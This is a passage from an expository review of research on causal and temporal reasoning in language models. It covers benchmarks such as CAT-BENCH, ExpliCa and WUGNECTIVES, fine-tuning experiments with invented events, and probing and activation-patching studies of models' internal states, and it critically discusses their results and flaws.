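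GPT-4o did well when the story agreed with common knowledge and poorly when it did not. Taking the answers from the model's own list again removed most of the difference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the smaller Llama models on stories that contradicted common knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the larger models have absorbed more knowledge, which then interferes. GPT-5 Thinking did significantly better.

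As in MAVEN-ERE, the answer key counts the cause of a cause as a cause. Indirect causes count according to the prompt, but a sensible reader might still hesitate to count them across a chain of 20 events.

### The same tests with real sentences

A model wrote all the stories above, so Yamin and colleagues repeated both tests with CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages, along with the sentences that express them. They joined claims into chains of three to nine events, such as fatigue leading to accidents and accidents to injury. They told each chain twice, once with sentences that GPT-4o wrote and once with original sentences from the web.

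Backward stories were again harder than forward ones, and they got harder as the chain got longer. To find links that contradict the model's stored knowledge, the team asked it whether the first thing typically affects the second and whether such an effect would be atypical. In one such link, the erosion of stream banks causes higher prices. About 5% of the relations in CauseNet contradicted the model's knowledge. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 stories with such links and 100 without.

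| GPT-4o, accuracy (%) | Asked directly | Step-by-step reasoning | Read off its own graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sentences, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o's sentences, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 81.6% and 48.8% on the web sentences when asked directly.

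The last column somewhat overstates the advantage of the graph method. The graph prompt asked for one chain that included all the events, so a model that followed the instruction could not answer that two events were unconnected, which is the mistake an implausible link makes likely. A model asked directly could make that mistake. The advantage may also depend on the chain being simple. When stories contained forks (one cause with several effects) or colliders (several causes of one effect), extracting a graph did not significantly improve the results, although the models' scores on these stories were only slightly lower to begin with.

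Some of the stories made of web sentences are also hard to read as coherent stories. One is supposed to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, bad credit to rejection, and rejection to anger, but the sentence about anger describes a workplace bully, while the other two are about loan applications. A reader who answered that the bankruptcy did not cause the anger would be marked wrong. This example may be one of the worst, since the team had a model check that neighbouring sentences followed logically, and both student readers judged 92% of the checked stories in this group fluent.

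### Which steps of a recipe have to wait

A recipe lists its steps in order, but only some of them depend on earlier ones. The cook must bake the cake before icing it, but can mix the icing before or after greasing the tin. A model that treats every earlier step as necessary for the later ones makes the *post hoc* mistake, which is easy to detect with recipes.

*CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses 57 recipes from a collection in which annotators had drawn arrows between steps that depend on each other. Two steps count as dependent if a path of arrows leads from one to the other. The 2,840 questions ask whether one step must happen before or after another, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly half. The table shows macro-F1 and how often each model was right about dependent and independent pairs.

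| | Macro-F1, answer only | Right (%), dependent / independent | Macro-F1, with explanation | Right (%), dependent / independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 76 / 46 | 0.68 | 97 / 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 50 / 69 | 0.57 | 71 / 45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 81 / 39 | 0.69 | 79 / 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 77 / 37 | 0.73 | 93 / 54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 92 / 19 | 0.70 | 86 / 57 |
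| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 84 / 23 | 0.50 | 82 / 26 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50 and always answering "yes" would score 0.33. GPT-4o came close to always answering "yes", finding a dependency in 81% of the pairs that have none. Gao and colleagues found the same over-attribution in GPT-4 with news articles, but missing labels are a less likely explanation here because the annotators mapped out the whole recipe.

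Asking for an explanation after the answer helped most models. The explanation came too late to influence the answer, so the request itself must have changed how the models answered. Reasoning before the answer, the usual method, raised GPT-4o's score only to 0.60 and made it answer "dependent" even more often. Five solved examples similar to the question raised its score to 0.68 without any explanation.

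Lal and colleagues also swapped two independent steps in the recipe and asked the same question again. GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time. They meant the swap to reveal models that rely on the order of the steps, but a model that relied only on position, and always said that the later step had to wait, would give the same answer both times. GPT-4o called 81% of the independent pairs dependent before the swap. Given the 48% figure, it must have switched from dependent to independent on at least 33% of all the pairs. It seems to have relied less on position than on the order cooks normally follow, and to have mistaken that order for a necessary one.

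Crowd workers rated how well the models explained their answers to 480 of the questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all averaged about 3.8, and Llama 3 8B averaged 3.3. When Lal and colleagues counted every explanation of a wrong answer as zero, the averages fell to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the larger models and to 1.9 for Llama. They point out that all of these averages are below 3, the neutral point, but the comparison is unfair because zero is below the bottom of the scale. The more useful finding is that models often gave convincing explanations for wrong answers, so a good explanation is poor evidence that the answer is right.

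GPT-4o reported too many dependencies, but it also missed some real ones. Among 50 of its wrong answers, the most common fault (40%) was missing a dependency that runs through a step in between. For example, the flour must be mixed before shortcakes can come out of the oven, but GPT-4o said the two steps were unrelated because the baking came in between.

Some of the official answers are doubtful too. The paper's main example is a recipe for shortcakes in which one step reads "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form". The official explanation assigns this step to the dough and concludes that it has nothing to do with whipping the cream, although cream forms stiff peaks and dough does not. The steps also appear to be out of order, as the cook pats the dough into circles after baking it. If there are many such recipes, some of the answers counted as models' mistakes are correct.

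Just before publication, Lal and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 0.80, the highest of any model in any condition, but was still a little better at recognising dependence than independence.

### Because, so, then and after

The word that joins two events can determine whether they are related as cause and effect or only in time. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) uses this to vary cause and order separately. It joins each of 600 sentence pairs with "so", "because", "then" and "after" in turn, in both sentence orders, which gives 4,800 items.

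| | First event mentioned came first | First event mentioned came second |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | so | because |
| Time only | then | after |

Fifteen native English speakers rated each item from 1 to 10 for how well the joining word fits, and the word with the highest average is the right answer. For example, "Martina has less chance of getting the flu" and "Martina has been vaccinated" go best with "because". The researchers removed pronouns and causal verbs, and checked that the words in related pairs were not more strongly associated than those in unrelated pairs, so simple word matching, which helps on COPA, should not work.

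They tested the models in two ways. One was to prompt them, by asking for ratings, for the missing word or for a choice between four letters. The other was to compute the perplexity of each version of the sentence:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. A low perplexity means that the model assigns high probability to the sentence's tokens, so the version with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. OpenAI doesn't give access to the numbers needed to compute perplexity for GPT-4o, so this method covers only the five small open models. None of the results below use solved examples, and random guessing would score 25%.

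| Accuracy (%) | so | then | because | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, by perplexity | 89 | 66 | 70 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, rating the sentences | 78 | 72 | 72 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, filling in the missing word | 16 | 49 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-4o, choosing a letter | 42 | 62 | 72 | 36 |

Miliani and colleagues conclude that models do best on causes told in order, tend to confuse temporal relations with causal ones, and depend heavily on the order in which the sentences mention events. The first conclusion holds only for the first two rows. The prompt may explain GPT-4o's 16% for "so". As printed in the paper, it lists "thus" instead of "so" as an option, and any answer not on the list counts as wrong.

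When GPT-4o erred, it usually got the order of events right but the type of relation wrong, mostly by treating events that merely followed one another as cause and effect. At least two of the open models rated "so" most likely even where people preferred "after", which reverses the order by making the event mentioned first the cause of an event that came before it. However, perplexity also depends on how common a word is in that position, and "so" may simply be more common than "after" between two clauses.

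Choosing "so" where people prefer "then" is a different kind of error from reversing the order of events. When one event causes another, both words are true, and the right answer depends on which one people prefer. People did separate the two fairly well. Raters preferred a causal word in 91% of the 400 items the researchers wrote as causal, and a temporal word in 88% of the 400 they wrote as purely temporal. GPT-4o's best result in any version of the test was 78%.

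Those counts come from an Italian version of the dataset. Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian*, tested 20 models on it, including five from OpenAI and one trained to reason. All did worse than on the English original, and they handled causal relations better than temporal ones. The researchers translated the sentences with ChatGPT, corrected them by hand and kept the English speakers' ratings, so some answers marked correct may not suit the Italian sentences.

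Larger models seem to be better at using what they learned in training. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in rating sentences rose from 27% at 0.5 billion parameters to 68% at 32 billion. Their accuracy by perplexity started higher, at 46%, but levelled off at about 60%. A small model's poor answer may therefore reflect trouble following instructions more than a poor grasp of causes.

### Invented words

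*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests what models infer from sentences about invented things, such as "wugs", "daxes" and an event called "Wugfest", so that stored knowledge can't help. If someone says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", then wugs are leafy vegetables. If the sentence begins "Although I hate leafy vegetables", the same conclusion follows, because the speaker prefers wugs despite that dislike.

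The dataset has 740 such sentences, each in 12 prompts. Guessing scores 50%. The researchers tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

- On causal words like "because" and "therefore", 13 of the models scored at least five points above chance. Only one, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, got more than 75% right.
- On words like "although" and "despite that", every model was at chance.
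- On words about time, like "before" and "once", results varied greatly between models and between words.

Narration order could help a model with words about time. Always choosing the event mentioned first would get 92.5% of the questions right when the joining word puts the first clause earlier, as "before" and "then" do, but only 56.4% for words like "after" and "once". A high score on the first group therefore doesn't show that a model understands the words. Brubaker and colleagues could not tell whether the models used this shortcut.

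Another version of the test uses real things, such as mangos and kale, in place of wugs and daxes. Scores were higher on this version, and larger models did better than smaller ones, whereas size had made no clear difference with invented words. Within this range of models, greater size therefore seems to have added knowledge of real things more than skill with connectives such as "because". Words like "although" were the hardest kind in both versions.

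The researchers used their own judgment to decide what follows from each sentence, and not everyone would agree with them. "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" is supposed to mean that Daxday started earlier, but a festival can also go ahead even though a competing one starts an hour later. The models did badly on these sentences, which the researchers take as further evidence that the models struggle with "even though". Some models may have done badly because the order really is unclear.

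### What control buys, and what artificial text costs

The two versions of the fundraiser story have the same events and causes but are told in different orders, so if a model answers differently, the order must be the reason. Collections of existing texts don't allow that comparison, because a news report and a novel differ in many other ways.

Controlled texts also reveal failures that would otherwise be too rare to notice. If 5% of causal links like those in CauseNet contradicted what GPT-4o learned in training, and it got 52.1% of those and 90.9% of the others right, its overall accuracy would be about 89%. That is only two points below its accuracy on the unsurprising links, so the overall score would hide the fact that it gets only about half of the surprising ones right. For someone who wants to know what happened in a particular accident or lawsuit, the surprising links may be the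 ones that matter.

Artificial text is also easier for models to read than real text. Even when order and cause didn't conflict, GPT-4o scored nine points lower on sentences from the web than on sentences it had written. In the stories about fundraisers and stressful jobs, a phrase marks every cause, while some of the academic papers that Saklad and colleagues used leave out some causes and effects. A model that passes all the tests in this section could still miss a cause that the text only implies.

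Most of the models in these studies are from 2024 or earlier. Models trained to reason at length did best wherever they could be compared with others. GPT-5 Thinking led on the backward stories, o1-preview on the recipes, and the small DeepSeek-trained model on most of the invented words. There appear to be no published results on any of these four tests for the leading models of late 2026. Those models would probably do better still, at least on the backward stories, where GPT-5 Thinking had already closed the gap.

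## Training models on invented events

A model that answers "smoking causes cancer" may have inferred the link from what it read about smokers, or it may have read that sentence thousands of times. Using invented words in a prompt rules out recall, but it only shows how a model handles information in the prompt. To test what a model infers from facts it learned in training, researchers train it on invented events that appear in no other text, then ask about something the training text never stated.

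Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, did this with Meta's Llama 2. (This is a different Joshi from the one behind *COLD*.)

### A hundred numbered events

1. A program drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, over 100 events with names like "event67".
2. It placed the events in time so that causes came before their effects.
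3. It generated 40,000 short scenarios for each version of the experiment. A scenario takes a few causal chains that have nothing to do with each other and states how pairs of events relate. Some statements are about time ("event67 occurred prior to event71"), some about whether two events happened in the same place, and some are counterfactual questions answered "yes" or "no". The statements about time often pair events from separate chains, so "before" is a poor guide to causes.
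4. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 36,000 of the scenarios. They trained a small set of added parameters and left the original network alone.
5. For each pair they compared three claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. They measured how probable the model found the event number at the end of each claim, averaged this over several wordings, and took the most probable claim as its answer.

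Guessing gets 33.3%. In the main runs, no training sentence says that anything caused anything.

### The event named first

"X preceded Y" and "Y followed X" state the same fact. Joshi and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sentences of the first form and another copy on sentences of the second form. They then tested both on pairs where X was a cause of Y. The table shows how often each model chose "X causes Y".

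| Training sentences | Test names X first ("X causes Y") | Test names Y first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| X first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

The models had learned which number comes first in a sentence and which comes second. Replacing the causal wording with neutral phrases such as "X is related to Y" gave almost the same results (98.14% and 0.92% for the first model). When the test mixed both orders, the first model found the cause 23.14% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Statements about place had a similar effect. A model trained on them in a fixed order answered that X caused Y for 90.5% of unrelated pairs when the test used the same order, and for 6.5% when it didn't.

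The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did the same. The models relied much less on position once about one training sentence in ten named the events in the opposite order. With an eighth as much training data, the effect was weaker for the model that had seen X first (52.77% against 35.18%), and it was strongest for the most frequent pairs. The models seem to have memorized particular pairs of names.

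### After it, therefore because of it

Joshi and colleagues then randomised the order of mention in all the training data and checked which conclusions the 7-billion-parameter model could draw.

| The training text states that | The model should conclude that | Right (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X came before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85 | 50 |
| X and Y happened in different places | neither caused the other | 84.5 | 33.3 |
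| Y would not have happened without X | X caused Y | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| Y would have happened anyway | X did not cause Y | 53.5 | 50 |

The model could infer that a causal link was absent, but only from the times and places of events. The inference from place is unreliable outside the experiment, since a phone call can start a quarrel in another city. The model learned nothing measurable from counterfactual statements, which are the most informative about causes. The percentages fit tests of 108 linked and 200 unlinked pairs, and at those sizes both counterfactual scores are within the range expected by chance.

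Recognizing that a later event Y did not cause an earlier event X is a modest achievement, and the model may have done so through faulty reasoning. When trained only on the order of events, it tended to conclude that the earlier event caused the later one, which is the *post hoc* fallacy. That mistake would also lead it to the correct answer that Y did not cause X.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models commit the fallacy because they chose "X causes Y" more than a third of the time. That threshold is too low, because a careful reasoner who ruled out "Y causes X" and guessed between the other two answers would choose "X causes Y" half the time. Better evidence comes from a two-option version, "X causes Y" or "X does not cause Y", in which the 7-billion-parameter model chose the first for 71.29% of pairs. In every test pair, though, X did cause Y, so the fallacy gave true answers.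 It would produce errors on pairs that have a temporal order but no causal link. Those pairs are far more common, since the graph seems to have about 108 direct links among 4,950 possible pairs.

Larger models committed the fallacy more often. Size helped on the last row of the table, where the larger models beat guessing, but no model beat guessing on the third row.

The fallacy was also easy to train away. The researchers added explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", and tested the model on others. It then answered "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", and was less often correct because all the test pairs were causal. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned not to infer causes from order, but it may instead have learned that a pair without an explicit causal statement has no causal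 link.

I would rely least on the counterfactual result because the format put the model at a disadvantage.

In a counterfactual training sentence, the names of both events come before the "yes" or "no" that says whether one depends on the other. The test measures how probable an event's number is after words like "event33 causes", not whether the model predicts the right "yes" or "no", and the model has seen the two names together whichever answer followed. Two of the six wordings printed for the positive case also ask whether X would have happened without X, which reveals nothing about Y. The sample sentences don't have this fault, and it may be a misprint.

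Models also make errors related to the fallacy when all the information is in the prompt and they don't have to store anything. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of 20 to 100 patients, some of whom had taken a medicine. Recovery was equally common with and without it, such as 40% in both groups, so the right rating for its effectiveness was 0 out of 100. The average rating was 76 from GPT-4o mini, 41 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Made-up treatments such as "Glimber medicine" got ratings at least as high as real ones, so memories of real drugs can't explain the error. But the study had no human comparison, and the ratings may be above 0 because models avoid the ends of a scale.

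Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task. In one task, they read two ambiguous situations and rated how strongly the events in each were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". The models were more inclined than people to see a causal story. But the task used only two situations, and a causal link was plausible in both, so a rating of 5 isn't necessarily a mistake.

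### Facts that only work in one direction

Joshi and colleagues tested models on facts stored in their parameters because a model trained on medical journals would have to rely on such facts. The drawback is that fine-tuning has weaknesses unrelated to causal reasoning. For example, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't produce "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse.

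Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning a model on facts with putting the facts in its prompt. The facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never picked the right name for a description. With the same sentences in its prompt, it almost always did. Fine-tuning also worked well when the researchers first had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the facts and added these to the training data.

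When Llama 2 fails to infer "X caused Y" from "Y would not have happened without X", the failure may come from fine-tuning rather than a poor grasp of counterfactuals. Putting the numbered events in a prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

The amount and variety of training also matter. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained GPT-2 small further on artificial statements about relations. The model's accuracy on inverse relations was 6% at the start, 38% after 30,000 samples and 99% after 50,000. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing how its training data was composed. Failure after one round of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model could never learn a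 relation.

Fine-tuned models can also infer too much. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models on facts about people with invented names. For a fifth of the people, the training text gave two facts, such as where they live and which language they speak. For the rest, it gave only the first, and the models had to predict the second. Some pairings were real (people in Paris speak French) and others arbitrary (people in a certain place write code in Java).

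The score is the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, counting from 0, so a random order would give 4.5. The models averaged between 0.00 and 0.13 on the real pairing, and 17 of the 20 averages on the arbitrary pairings were below 2. Four people per group could be enough to establish the association.

Huang and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. They proved that in a one-layer network it favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, which roughly means solutions that use few separate patterns. A single link from "Paris" to "Java" is simpler than an entry for each person, whether or not living in Paris has any effect on programming. The link is a sensible basis for prediction, since every Parisian in the training data did write Java. It becomes an error only when someone treats the association as a cause, which is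 the same step a model takes when it infers that one event caused another because it happened first.

### Learning how to find causes

The experiments with numbered events test whether a model draws causal conclusions from facts it has learned. A model might also learn from text how to *discover* causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this first with small networks that learned by imitation.

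Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the best way to raise one of them. The network was trained only to predict the expert's actions. D never influenced E in training, but in the test, either changing D was the best way to raise E or the best choice affected E through D. The network still achieved nearly the best possible result. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or following correlations.

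The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture decided which object earned a reward. The four solved examples in its prompt covered only two of these features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, and failed without them.

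These results count against a strong reading of Judea Pearl's three levels, according to which a system that learns only from recorded data can never get beyond association. Lampinen and colleagues point out that text contains reports of interventions. A scientific article describes what someone changed and what happened next, and its results remain experimental evidence even for readers who didn't run the experiment.

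These results don't contradict the findings about Llama 2, because the tasks were very different. The networks saw a great many complete experiments and could run their own in the test. Llama 2 could not experiment and read isolated statements about the order of events, and order alone isn't enough to identify a cause. Lampinen and colleagues limit their claim to small systems without feedback loops, and expect active training to work better.

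Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that ordinary pretraining already resembles experimenting. A model sees similar word sequences in many contexts and can learn which changes affect what follows. The position result fits this account well. While the order of names never varied, the model could not learn from the data that it was irrelevant, but a few reversed sentences were enough to teach it. However, a model observes only changes in the next word this way, and whether these match changes in the world depends on what people write.

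### From fine-tuning back to pretraining

Joshi and colleagues suspect that pretraining text supports the position rule. They took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched The Pile, a large public collection of training text, for places where both terms occurred within 50 characters of each other. The cause came first 60.77% of the time. This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the order in which events happen is only weakly linked to the order in which news text mentions them.

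The two studies counted different things: smoking and cancer are general terms, and "smoking causes cancer" is a natural way to state a general claim, while the news reports describe particular events. The figures, 61% and 56%, are also fairly close. A model that always took the first-mentioned term as the cause would be wrong on about four in ten of the familiar relations.

Neither figure is enough to explain the position result. The order was the same every time in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to explain the result without pretraining, and reversing only a tenth of the sentences weakened the effect. Particular pairs of words may have a much more fixed order in real text than the published average suggests. The rule that Llama 2 learned also concerned particular pairs of names. But GPT-4o takes the first event in a backward story for the cause even with events it has never seen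 paired, so that habit must have a different source.

The numbered events show that pretraining had not given Llama 2 a reliable rule for inferring causes from newly learned counterfactuals. They can't show how the model learned that smoking causes cancer. Pretraining presents a real causal relation in many wordings, alongside mechanisms, exceptions and arguments, while "event67" has no properties at all. This rules out recall, but it also removes most of what a reader would reason from. The models also date from 2023, and fine-tuning on 36,000 scenarios is tiny compared with pretraining.

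In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) studied real pretraining data instead of invented events. They took conclusions from medical abstracts in The Pile, and from others published too late to be included, and had models classify each sentence as stating a direct cause, a hedged cause, a correlation or no relationship. Models trained on The Pile did no better on sentences they had seen than on new ones, and the scores differed by less than 1.5 points. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes, and that more exposure would not help.

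The models were too weak at the task for the comparison to support that. Those trained on The Pile scored between 17.5% and 25.1%, about the same as or worse than the 25% expected from random guessing, and a model that can't do a task will do equally badly on familiar and unfamiliar items. Qwen-7B, the only model not trained on The Pile, scored highest at 32.8%. About 42% of the sentences state no relationship, so giving that answer every time would have beaten all seven models.

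## What a model's internal states reveal

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks information or has it and fails to use it. Llama 2, for instance, may have picked up some causal information from the numbered events, even though the test questions did not bring it out. Researchers can look for such information in the internal values a model computes as it processes the text. They can also change those values and see whether the answer changes.

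### How a classifier reads a hidden state

A diagnostic classifier works on a token's hidden state, the numbers a layer computes for that token. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B there are 2,560 of them at each of 36 layers. To test whether the states show which of two events came first, a researcher usually takes one token per passage, often the last, and fits a formula:

P(the nap came before the alarm) = σ(w·h + b)

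Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant added to the weighted sum, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, and the researcher repeats the training for each layer. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states, and moving a state in that direction raises the predicted probability.

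The classifier has thousands of weights, so it may learn the task by itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training it again on shuffled labels. Belinkov defines their measure, selectivity, as the accuracy with true labels minus the accuracy with shuffled ones. Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity tends to be high for linear classifiers like the one above and low for more complex ones.

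The random-label check suits properties of single words, because the same word appears in both training and testing, and a classifier can memorise a random label for it. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the check to whole sentences. If every test sentence is new, a classifier of any size trained on random labels will score about 50%, so passing the check means little. Another common control, replacing w with a random direction, is also easy to beat.

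Neither control detects when the wording alone reveals the property. If the word "after" appears only in passages with one of the two orders, a classifier can recover the order from almost any numerical encoding of the text, including one from an untrained network. A stricter comparison uses a second classifier that receives only the text, for example as word counts.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, used a better control in an artificial setting. They studied a small language model trained on programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. The training text showed the grid at the start and end of each program but never in between. They trained one classifier to read the in-between grids from the model's states, and another to read the grids that would have resulted if the commands had meant something else. Both classifiers have the same chance to learn the task by themselves,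 so if the first does better, the difference must come from the model. By this test, the model had learned to represent the in-between grids. The method requires knowing what the text would have been under different rules, which is hard to determine for stories about everyday events.

### Changing the state to see whether the answer changes

Even a well-controlled classifier shows only that a model's states contain the information, not that the model uses it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a certain property could not help with the task, and classifiers could still predict the property from the models' states.

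Researchers therefore intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy part of the state from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction v to the state as the model runs:

h ← h + αv

If pushing a model's internal state in one direction changes its answer, and pushes of the same size in random directions do not, then later layers respond to that direction. Blocking attention from the evidence in METER's passages is a related intervention.

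### Cause and effect in GPT-2

Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, looked for causal reasoning in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts" and measured what share of each head's attention runs between the words of the cause and those of the effect. The heads with the largest shares were mostly in the first two or three layers. The heads that attend to the words "because" and "so" were more spread out across the layers.

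Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers handle the syntax of causal sentences. The measure alone can't show that, because a head that attends broadly to earlier words would link the two halves of any sentence, including one joined by "and".

They then looked for meaning with activation patching. They changed one word to make a sentence nonsensical, as when "we went shopping because we were bored" becomes "because we were sleepy", and swapped the output of one head at a time between the two runs. Three heads affected the prediction most in the majority of sentence templates: head 8 in layer 8, head 0 in layer 10 and head 2 in layer 11. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 11 is the last.)

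This is better evidence than the attention shares because it shows an effect on the output. But a nonsensical sentence also contains words that seldom go together, so the heads may only respond to the fact that "sandwich" usually appears with "eat" and not with "sing". Word-count systems scored 65–71% on COPA using this sort of association.

### The direction of causation in "so ... that"

English has sentences that look alike and differ in what causes what:

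- "It was so big that it fell over." The size caused the fall.
- "I was so happy that I was freed." Being freed caused the happiness.
- "I was so certain that I saw you." Neither caused the other.

In *Constructions Are So Difficult*, Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) collected 323 such sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers on the last layer of Llama 2 and on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole sentences) from OpenAI's ada-002. No adjective appeared in both training and testing, so a classifier could not succeed by learning that "big" goes with one label. A classifier based on word counts was the baseline.

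The classifiers that used whole sentences beat the baseline at telling the "so big" type from both the "so certain" type and the "so happy" type. The "so big" and "so happy" types differ in the direction of causation. Classifiers that used only the state of the adjective did not beat the baseline on either task.

The answers Llama 2 gave were much worse than its states would suggest. When Zhou and colleagues asked whether the two parts of a sentence were causally related, it was right about over 90% of the causal sentences and only 9% of the "so certain" ones, because it nearly always said yes. Its states therefore distinguished sentences that its answers did not. Asked which part caused the other, it did somewhat better:

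| Right (%) when choosing between the two directions | Adjective is the cause | Clause is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45 | 78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 79 |

The classifiers could be detecting something that is only correlated with the direction of causation, such as whether an event is something the speaker did ("I cried") or something that happened to him ("I was freed"). Zhou and colleagues did not alter the states, so their results don't show whether Llama 2 uses the information the classifiers detect.

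Steering has had little success with causal reasoning so far. *Vernier* (2026) examines how models' answers to causal questions depend on the variables' names. No single direction added to the models' internal states removed this dependence, although the same method partly worked on versions of the problem that did not involve causes.

### Knowing dates is not ordering events

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read locations and dates from the internal states of Meta's LLaMA models with a linear formula. Their result became a well-known argument that language models contain a model of the world. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues objected that the result showed no link between these states and what the model does, and they tested for one using locations.

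In two models with under 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, researchers adjusted the internal states for city names so that a classifier placed the cities closer to their true coordinates. The models then named the right country more often, and adjusting the states the opposite way made them worse at this. The experiment did not cover dates.

*The Other Mind* (2025) describes linear classifiers that use the internal states of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models to estimate how far apart two calendar years are. The study used about 500,000 pairs of years.

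These results are weak evidence of how well models order events in stories. A model that can place 1939 after 1875 still has to work out from the verb form "had ... fallen asleep" that Omar's nap came before the alarm, because the text gives no time for the nap. Dates were also rare in the narratives Sakhawat and colleagues used, and even the best of their five models got about a quarter of its usable answers wrong.

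The gap between representing time and reasoning about it also appears within a single model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B handles time horizons, meaning how far ahead the consequences of a choice matter. A classifier at layer 26 told short horizons from long ones with 99.2% accuracy. They also gave the model a deadline for getting money and had it choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. For deadlines of one to five years, only the smaller sum arrives in time, yet the model picked the larger one 47–53% of the time, mostly choosing by the option's position in the prompt.

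The failure is typical of smaller models. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 respected the deadline in 95–100% of cases.

### How models encode a time horizon

*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, November 2026) is a broader study of time horizons, covering seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In one of its two sets of sentences, a phrase states the horizon ("The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" or "in five years"). In the other, the reader has to infer it from the activity, such as "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan".

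They trained a classifier at every layer to tell short from long. Separately, they showed each model two solved examples and asked it to label the same sentences. The table shows five of the models, with the classifier's best layer for each.

| Accuracy (%) | Stated: classifier | Stated: model's answer | Implied: classifier | Implied: model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 87.2 |
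| Qwen3-14B | 98.9 | 92.0 | 99.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 98.9 | 87.2 | 99.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.8 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 75.2 |
| Pythia-12B | 99.0 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 69.7 |

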